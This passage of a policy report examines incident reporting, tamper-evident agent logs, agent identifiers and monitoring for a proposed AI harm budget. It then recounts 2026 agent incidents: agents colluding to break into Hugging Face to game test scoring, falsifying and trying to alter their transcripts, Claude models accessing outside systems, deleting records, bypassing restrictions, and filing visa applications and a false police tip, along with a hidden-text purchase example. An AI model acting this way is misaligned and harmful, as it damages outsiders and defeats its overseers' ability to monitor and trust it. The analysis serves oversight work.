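| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability | Accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Deployers to a regulator, with customers as a check |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whichever types the cap covers |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Harm |
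| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Named deployers, and confidentiality for customers |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Audit and penalties |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A regulator that collected only the harms needed for a budget would therefore miss most of the warnings. It would probably need a separate, non-punitive channel for near misses, like US aviation's.

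Customers are a useful check only if their complaints reach the regulator. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For a shopping agent, the service provider is the deployer, so the complaint would go to the company whose account it would contradict. A reporting duty would therefore have to cover complaints as well as harms the deployer finds through monitoring.

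Vague or generous exemptions can also lead to underreporting. Some US states didn't require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then left out breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole went on to receive 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. If a harm budget exempted purchases that the customer had "confirmed", some deployers would count a box ticked by default as confirmation.

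### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug regulators have worked for decades with reports they know are incomplete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a reporting system called MedWatch. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file 90% of its reports. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that voluntary reporting missed a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions.

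Because so much is missing, analysts look for unusual patterns in the reports they have. A standard measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of one product's reports that mention a particular problem by the same share for all other products.

Suppose a regulator has 200 complaints about one shopping agent, and 30 of them (15%) concern unauthorised purchases. It also has 3,000 complaints about other agents, and 90 of those (3%) concern unauthorised purchases. The ratio of the two percentages is 5. A common rule in drug safety monitoring treats a ratio of 2 or more as a signal worth investigating, as long as there are at least three cases and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation.

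The calculation doesn't require anyone to know how many tasks the agents ran or how many customers didn't complain. But publicity can distort the ratio. If a newspaper writes about one agent's unauthorised purchases, more of that agent's customers may complain about them, and the ratio will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The ratio also doesn't measure the amount of harm. If the agent began to cause twice as many problems of every kind, it might have 60 complaints about unauthorised purchases out of 400, and the ratio would still be 5.

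For similar reasons, the FDA warns that device reports alone can't establish how often a problem occurs or which of two devices is safer. When reports suggest a serious problem with a drug, investigators turn to sources such as insurance records, which show how many patients took it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours similar adverse-event reporting for AI, and suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks it uncovers.

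### Finding new kinds of harm

Incident databases are good at revealing problems nobody had planned for. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, a volunteer maintaining a software project rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. One such case is enough for developers to start testing for that behaviour.

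A database with large gaps can still show what kinds of failure occur. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 cases into 12 kinds, such as exceeding the user's request or continuing after an order to stop. Their search had probably missed about a quarter of the relevant records, but the 23 missed cases they identified all fitted the same 12 kinds. Harms that never reach the press could still add new ones.

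Enforcing a cap is much harder. In principle, a regulator could use a database to prove that a company had exceeded its cap, because recorded harm is a minimum. But the headphones deployer would exceed its cap only at its 477th unauthorised purchase, and newspapers are unlikely to cover more than a few of those. The records would also be weak evidence for a penalty. The AIID's titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly", the OECD doesn't independently verify the articles it uses, and many stories name the developer of the model but not the deployer. A deployer with no recorded incidents could still have made thousands of unauthorised purchases. A regulator could reasonably use such records only to decide which deployers to inspect first.

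## Agent logs and agent identifiers

The agent log, the stored record of an agent's instructions, inputs, tool calls and outputs, is usually the best evidence of why the agent made an unauthorised purchase. The deployer normally keeps the log, and under a harm budget it would have an obvious incentive to discard the parts that counted against it.

### What an investigator looks for

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across customers, including its training, its system prompt (standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task, such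 as overlooking or misunderstanding something, making a bad choice or carrying out a sound one incorrectly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The approach comes from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back to the airline's practices. In the headphones case, each group suggests a possible explanation that different records could confirm:

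| Group | Possible cause of the purchase | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The deployer had removed a confirmation step the week before | History of changes to the scaffolding |
| Contextual factor | The seller's page contained hidden text telling agents to buy | The page as the agent received it |
| Cognitive error | The agent treated a request for a comparison as permission to buy | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

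All three could be true at once, and a regulator would need to know which were, because they point to different companies. The missing confirmation step counts against the deployer and the hidden text against the seller, while the misread request may reflect how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues want to find causes so that companies can fix them, and they offer no way to assign each cause a percentage of the responsibility. A regulator could learn what happened from a good log, but someone would still have to decide on a split such as 70/30.

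Investigators may also want to run the task again, which requires the exact version of the model, its settings, all its inputs and access to the same system. Agents can behave differently each time, so many repeats would be more informative than one. If the agent bought the headphones in 30 of 100 repeats, the deployer would find it hard to argue that the purchase was a rare event.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include a redacted log, the versions of the model and system, and a description of the tools. Companies would keep the full records and give them to investigators on request.

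### The headphones purchase, line by line

A log of the purchase might look like this:

| Entry | Time | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | The deployer's standing instructions: help customers find and buy products |
| 2 | 10:02:04 | The customer's request to compare headphone prices and report back |
| 3 | 10:02:30 | A search, with prices from three shops |
| 4 | 10:03:10 | The seller's page, with a price of $300 and a notice that the offer ends today |
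| 5 | 10:03:15 | The model's reasoning: the price is the lowest and will rise, so buying now saves money |
| 6 | 10:03:18 | An instruction to the payment tool to charge $300 to the stored card, with customer approval set to "not required" |
| 7 | 10:03:20 | The payment tool's reply that the charge succeeded |
| 8 | 10:03:25 | A message telling the customer that the headphones are on their way |

Only entry 2 shows that the purchase was unauthorised. Without it, the log would record an ordinary sale. The general instruction in entry 1 to help people buy things gives the deployer a partial defence, but the customer's specific request should have taken priority over it.

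Entry 4 is useful only if the deployer saved the page itself. If it saved only the address, the seller could since have removed any hidden text, and nobody could tell whether the agent had made its own mistake or followed an attacker's instruction. The difference matters under the US guidance that defines control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions as a possible control incident, but it classes an action that follows an attacker's hidden text as instructed, so that action wouldn't be the primary cause of a control incident. A $300 purchase might not be significant enough to count either way.

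Investigators should treat the reasoning in entry 5 as a lead, even though it seems to explain everything. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

Entry 6 shows that the payment tool didn't require the customer's approval, but not who chose that setting or when. The deployer's software change history might show that an engineer had switched approval off for everyone, or the customer's account settings might show that she had agreed to automatic purchases months earlier. So even a complete log of this task could leave out who chose the setting, which matters most for deciding the deployer's share of responsibility.

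### Who could answer which question

Several companies hold parts of the evidence, and none has all of it:

| Company | What it can answer alone | What it can't answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether it had recently changed the model's training | Why the payment tool didn't ask for approval |
| Deployer | What the customer requested and which safeguards were on | Whether the model's training made it likely to ignore the request |
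| Payment company (the tool provider) | When the card was charged, and how much | Whether the customer wanted the headphones |
| Seller | What its page contained and why it refused a refund | Whether a person or an agent placed the order |

The developer may have a second copy of entries 1 to 6, because the deployer's software often sends this text to a model on the developer's servers. A regulator could compare the two copies if the developer still had its copy. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to approved customers under which the companies stored nothing by default.

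Thirty days is a short time to keep records of a card purchase. If the agent bought the headphones on 3 March and the customer opened her monthly statement 34 days later, on 6 April, the developer's copy would be gone. The model's version number and training records would probably survive, but they wouldn't show what she had asked for.

### Identifying an agent from outside

The customer knows which shopping service she used, but the seller doesn't. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that would let outsiders link an action to an agent and to someone responsible for it.

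Identity binding means checking the identity of a person or company, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only for good reason, much as internet providers give criminal investigators information about their users.

An agent identifier is a unique label for one running copy of an agent, which Chan and colleagues call an instance. Two customers may use the same shopping agent, but each customer's instance has its own history, tools and permissions. The identifier could link to certificates, which are checkable claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. Stopping one agent from copying another's identifier would require cryptography.

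For the headphones, the system could work as follows:

1. The deployer gives the instance an identifier and registers with an intermediary as the company responsible.
2. The agent presents the identifier at the checkout.
3. The seller checks that it is genuine and stores it with the order.
4. When the customer disputes the charge, the seller sends the identifier to the regulator.
5. The regulator gets the deployer's name from the intermediary and asks the deployer for the matching log.

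Many online services already give each program a key or token that identifies the account it is using. But a token from one shop doesn't identify the agent at another, and it can't link an agent to the helper agents it creates. Internet addresses are also unreliable identifiers, because they change and many users can share one. With a common identifier, a regulator could find that the same agent had made unauthorised purchases at 50 shops, even if each shop had a record of only one.

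Knowing who deployed an agent wouldn't settle who was to blame for a harm, just as a number plate doesn't show who caused a crash. The certificates could also be misleading. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. One study found that the websites it had certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

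Identifiers create risks too. An attacker could steal one or use it to pick out the agents of wealthy customers. Sellers also gain little from checking identifiers until many agents have them, and deployers gain little from issuing them until many sellers check.

### Reporting channels for outsiders

An identifier is most useful if the seller has somewhere to send it. Chan and colleagues therefore propose incident reporting systems with tools for collecting evidence and filing reports, filters for false reports, and methods for handling many reports at once. Both people and agents could file reports. If one company's agent passes harmful code to another company's agent, the first company may never see the damage, but the second agent could report it.

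Filtering complaints would be especially important under a harm budget, because a competitor could use AI to write thousands of convincing ones and push a rival over its cap. Requiring an order number and an agent identifier would stop the crudest attempts, since the regulator could check both against the payment company's records. But the requirement would also exclude victims who had neither, such as someone whose data an agent had leaked.

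The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that organisations create channels for affected outsiders to report control incidents. It also lists collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten key practices. But the practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance says only that they "may also apply" to deployers.

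### Agent-identity standards in late 2026

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, began asking how to identify agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out ideas for a possible project at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a conference talk on the results.

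In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* said that people routinely share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. It argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. Companies can already do much of this for agents on their own systems by adapting existing software standards. Shops and other consumer services have a harder task, because they don't control their customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a human. Work on credentials that would link a consumer's agent to its user was still at an early stage.

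By mid-November, NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and was inviting more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use in place of AI.) The agency was still deciding on the project's scope and whether a demonstration was the best way to address the problem. It hadn't yet written a draft project description, so a common standard for agent identifiers was probably a long way off.

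Payment companies are moving faster. In October 2025, Visa introduced a system for cryptographically verifying agents that make payments, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. The system could verify the agent in the headphones purchase if the deployer and the seller both used it. It wouldn't help with an agent that deleted a file or sent a damaging email.

### Making changes to a log detectable

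Once a regulator has found the right deployer, it needs to be able to trust the deployer's log. After a complaint, the deployer could edit entry 2 so that the customer appeared to have asked for a purchase. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable. Software calculates a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Each new entry stores the hash of the previous one, and the software regularly sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as the regulator.

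Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a hash of 64 characters. In a simplified example, software turns the text of each entry into a three-digit code. It then multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the new code and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. For the first entry, it uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
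| Customer asks for a price comparison | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Agent pays $300 | 873 | 7 × 412 + 873 = 3,757 | 757 |
| Agent tells the customer | 256 | 7 × 757 + 256 = 5,555 | 555 |

The regulator receives the number 555 at the end of the day. A week later, the deployer rewrites the first entry as a request to buy headphones, which has the code 438. The second entry still contains the old hash, 412, so anyone who checks the log will see that the two don't match.

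If the deployer recalculated the whole chain to hide the mismatch, the hashes would become 438, 939 and 829. The log would be consistent again, but it would end in 829 instead of the 555 that the regulator has on file. The regulator could also detect a deleted payment, because the remaining two entries would end in 140.

This toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so the deployer could keep rewording the false entry until the chain ended in 555. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, far too many for that approach to work.

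The outside copy is essential because without it the deployer could rebuild the chain at any time. In the 1990s, the company Surety solved this problem by printing a hash of its customers' records in the New York Times each week, so changing a record undetected would have meant changing every library's copy of the newspaper. If the regulator receives one hash a day, the deployer can rewrite that day's entries until it sends the hash. Sending a hash every hour would leave less time, and few customers would have complained before the hour was up.

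With the regulator's copy of the hash, an auditor can establish that nobody has altered the log since the regulator received that copy, but not that the log was complete or true in the first place. If the deployer's software never recorded the customer's request, or recorded a false one at 10:02, the hashes will still match.

Other evidence has to fill those gaps. The payment company could list every charge by the deployer's agents, and an auditor could look for charges with no matching log. This would work much better if agents had identifiers, because the payment company could then separate their charges from the customers' own. To protect entry 2, the deployer could send each customer a copy of her request as soon as the task began, and she could compare it with the log if a dispute arose. Neither check would catch an agent that copied her address to another website, since neither the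 payment company nor the customer would have a record of it.

### What EU law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that supply the systems) and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Regulators can request the provider's logs.

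These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys.

Even then, they won't cover the headphones, because shopping isn't on the high-risk list, though they will require logs from an agent that rejects job applicants. The Act also specifies little about what a log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A company might satisfy Article 12 with a record of events that omits the model's reasoning and the pages it read, two of the records investigators would most want.

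Keeping agent logs for six months would be long enough for most card disputes, but not for harm that people discover later, including harm that companies find by searching old records. EU power plants must keep their emissions data for at least ten years. Keeping full agent logs that long would be harder to justify because they can contain customers' private messages.

### What it takes to keep and read the logs

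Few companies seem ready to record and check everything their agents do. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that no mature system exists for monitoring agents at the scale companies are deploying them. Srikumar leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that can act directly, such as by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

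Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They say that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would become impractically expensive, and that the data would be spread across companies that don't share it.

Storage alone probably wouldn't prevent the shopping service from keeping logs. If each task produced 15 megabytes of log, mostly screenshots, 10,000 tasks a day would fill about 55 terabytes in a year. Storing that much at 2 cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $1,100 a month.

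Checking the logs is more expensive. Anthropic's software for detecting policy violations in model outputs at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on the small share that looked risky. Other deployers may not be able to cut the cost as much. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agents.

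People then have to review what the software flags. Cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of security centre staff experience burnout. If software flagged 2% of the shopping service's tasks, or 200 a day, and each took ten minutes to review, the deployer would need about 33 hours of work a day, or more than four full-time reviewers. Even if the software caught every unauthorised purchase, only about four of the 200 flagged tasks would involve one.

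The two main ways to reduce this work are to focus on risky agents and to take samples. Partnership on AI would base the level of monitoring on how much damage an agent could do, how reversible that damage is and how freely the agent can choose its tools. By these criteria, an agent that can charge stored cards needs closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping logs for longer when agents can buy things with users' accounts.

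This is sensible, but it relies on companies knowing in advance where harm will occur. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves argue that monitoring is needed because some failures are impossible to predict. The meeting agent might email a confidential summary to the wrong person, and a thin log might not show why. A regulator should at least require a basic record from every agent, including its tools, its actions and the requests it received.

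Keeping only a sample of logs works better for estimating how often harm occurs than for investigating individual cases. Network engineers often record one in every thousand packets, which is enough to follow general traffic. If the shopping service kept full logs for one task in 20, it would expect to capture 73 of its 1,460 unauthorised purchases a year. Multiplying by 20 would estimate the total to within about 23%, with 95% confidence. But if a customer complained about a purchase, there would be a 95% chance that the service had no full log of it. A deployer could therefore review only a sample of its logs, but it should keep the log of every task that ends in a payment.

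Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format that lists the model, the tools and the data an agent accessed. Without one, a verifier would have to learn a new system for each deployer.

### The privacy objection

Full logs would contain a lot of private information. The headphones log includes the customer's shopping habits and might also include her address and anything else on the screen. An agent that answers email would store messages from people who never agreed to use it. Companies often leave passwords and access keys unprotected in logs, as NIST points out, so a thief who stole the logs might be able to enter customers' accounts. Such a theft could easily do more damage than the purchases the logs were meant to document.

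Chan and colleagues accept that using identifiers to link agents to real people could expose those people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that this identity binding won't be appropriate for every use.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. The 34-day example suggests that the initial period should be longer than a month for card purchases. A deployer could also delete parts of a log at different times, for example by removing screenshots and web pages after 90 days but keeping the request, the approval setting and the payment for a year. Investigators would then lose the evidence of any hidden text in older cases, which seems acceptable.

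A deployer can delete text early without breaking a tamper-evident log. In the toy example, the deployer could erase the customer's words and keep only their code, 412. An auditor could still recalculate the chain and see that an entry had once existed. In a real system, the deployer would mix random characters into the text before calculating its code, because otherwise someone could guess a short request and check the guess against the code. The deployer would have to erase those characters along with the text.

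A second reply is to keep the logs sealed. Until a dispute arises, the regulator needs only the hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the customer. The deployer could encrypt the log and give the key to an intermediary, which would release the key for a specific complaint or audit. This protects customers from casual snooping by the regulator and its auditors, but protects them less from the deployer, whose agent has to read the information to do its work.

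Sampling can also limit how many people's logs an auditor reads. In the earlier example of a deployer that hid two-thirds of its harm, a random sample of 10,000 tasks was enough to expose the fraud. That is less than 0.3% of the year's tasks, so nearly all customers' logs could stay sealed.

These measures don't solve the problem for customers with the most sensitive data. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist that its AI supplier store nothing. Ezell and colleagues would limit no-storage agreements to carefully chosen customers. For a harm budget, the hospital could keep the log itself, but the regulator would then depend on the hospital's copy alone.

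### Agents that run on a user's own computer

Everything so far assumes that a company runs the agent. But a user can download a model and run an agent on a home computer, and then no company has to receive a copy of the log. Chan and colleagues say no intermediary can monitor such agents, and suggest relying on reports from the people and businesses that interact with the agents.

Those people may not know that they have dealt with an agent. NIST notes that local agents often work through the user's account with the user's permissions. If a local agent bought the headphones through the customer's browser, the seller and the payment company would see only the customer. She could read the log if the software had kept one, but she could also edit or delete it, and no regulator would have a hash to compare it with.

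It is also unclear whose budget the $300 would count against. The customer put the agent to work, so she is in effect both the deployer and the victim. The developer of the model may not know that she has downloaded it. If logging rules made commercial shopping agents more expensive or less private, some customers would probably switch to local ones. Recorded harm would then fall even if agents made as many unauthorised purchases as before.

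## How the agent incidents of 2026 were found, disclosed and investigated

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, submitted false information to government websites and posted on outside sites without permission. Both companies were unusually well placed to notice, because they had trained the models, ran the agents and held the logs. Even so, Anthropic took about seven months to find one incident, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged another only after outside researchers published it.

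### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way. On 11 July, many of these began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack died down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended.

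Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the attack just over a week before Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July. The public therefore heard about the attack roughly ten days after it began. In the meantime, agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's systems.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models.

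The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set was a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

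About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already released to the public, but they ran without its usual cybersecurity filters.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the flaw the test specifies. The agents' reasoning shows them looking for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser aim. Hugging Face's losses would be the same in either case, but the cause affects who should answer for them, because whoever sets an impossible task is partly at fault.

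METR investigated seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the role of the test, the order of events, and the agents' cooperation, reasoning and concealment, but not how much damage Hugging Face suffered. A regulator would record one incident or 700 agents, depending on which it counted. A harm budget would need the cost of the repairs and of whatever the attack exposed, and probably only Hugging Face could supply those figures.

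### How far METR could trust the records

To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that they covered a little over 90% of that activity. A small amount of communication also took place off the board.

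A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if METR had traced every message in it, as many as 3% of all the messages could have come from agents METR had no record of.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had made while experimenting with ways to mislead the scorer. The false entries METR found were small and obvious. Some agents also tried to delete or alter records afterwards. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded, but it couldn't rule this out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it.

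Tamper-evident logging could expose entries that were later rewritten, but not entries that were false when first written. In this case, the deployer would also have been a victim of the falsification, unlike the dishonest deployer in the headphones example.

The amount of text to read was another problem. A transcript of a million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of the actual transcripts were several times longer. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

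The analysis agents made mistakes that took METR some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Anyone auditing agents at this scale will probably have to use AI in the same way, so they should use a different model from the one under investigation and check a random sample by hand.

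METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

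METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, its staff knew they might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR risked losing access, much as Gujarat's auditors risked losing their fees, and Brundage and colleagues had warned about this kind of dependence.

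According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to METR's report, several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which may be relevant to that allegation. If those earlier boards harmed nobody outside the company, a budget that counted only harm would have excluded them. A separate system for reporting near misses might have drawn attention to them before July.

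### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It searched its records three times, as Anthropic described in September:

| Search | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests | Three incidents |
| August | Transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| After that | About 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work | The same four, and no others as severe |

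In all four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk from a company and deleted some of the company's records.

The first search relied on AI agents, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. The company noticed the missing transcripts only while assembling records for an investigation by METR. Preparing for that outside investigation helped Anthropic uncover an incident before METR had read anything.

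In the third search, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that it missed nothing. A method that catches only 70% of incidents would still have a 24% chance of catching all four.

An auditor could test such a search more strictly by planting artificial incidents in the records. If the search found all of 60 planted incidents, it would probably be catching at least 95% of incidents like them. Real incidents might be harder to spot, so that figure could be somewhat too high for them.

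Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

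The change in explanation would matter for how a harm account divides responsibility. Under the July explanation, much of the responsibility lies with the faulty test environment, and an outside partner had built the tests, whereas under the September explanation more of it lies with the developer of the models. A regulator would need to allow for such corrections, much as NHTSA requires updates to crash reports when important facts change.

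Anthropic then tested its newer monitoring tools on the incidents. Tools that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a tool that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Jang's language model had a similar weakness when it relied on companies' own accounts of car crashes.

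METR has since agreed to investigate these four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, whereas METR spent six days on site at OpenAI. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published a second group of cases, which it considered much less serious. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact.

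The company withheld the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the report hard for outsiders to check, because they can't match an unnamed case to a complaint or tell whether a case that later appears in the news is already in the report.

Officials soon identified two of the organisations. One was the State Department. Anthropic had told the department on 8 October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department hadn't processed any of them. The other was the Philadelphia police, who had received a false tip about an unsolved murder.

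Anthropic found the wider pattern by reviewing transcripts, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported. The organisations affected heard about it weeks or months after the event:

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic told the agency | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May | 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |
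| Nineteen more visa applications | August | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

If someone had noticed the first application in May, Anthropic might have prevented the nineteen in August. Late detection delays the accounting of harm and can also allow an uncorrected agent to repeat it.

The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic had instructed to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form as if it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic told them to look.

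Claude submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic detected it at some point during a later review and notified the police on 7 October. The authorities called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

A company can be slow to detect an incident or slow to report it, and a regulator would need the date of detection to tell which happened. Suppose Anthropic found the tip on 5 October. It would then have reported it within two days, easily meeting a five-day deadline like NHTSA's, and weak monitoring would have caused nearly all of the delay. If it found the tip on 5 September, it would have taken a month to tell the police. A deadline that starts at detection doesn't require companies to monitor well, and it may even reward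 a company for not looking. A harm budget would therefore also need a rule on how often companies must search their records.

The police already had a copy of the tip, but it didn't help them. Even a detective who read it would have had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI model. If the website had required agents to present an identifier, the police could have filtered out the tip or traced it themselves, though an agent might have filled in the form without one.

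It is also doubtful whether the tip belongs in a harm account, because the spam filter made it close to a near miss. If it had reached a detective who spent two days on it, the police would have lost perhaps $1,000 of staff time, and the victim's family might have been given false hope. The visa applications were similar, since someone happened to find them before the department had worked on them. Whether an act like this counts as harm can depend on how the recipient's software handles it.

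The US category of control incident would cover such cases better because it doesn't depend on damage to an outsider. The tip is still not a clear example, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on the page, so submitting the form may not count as an uninstructed action.

According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to demand that AI companies report such incidents.

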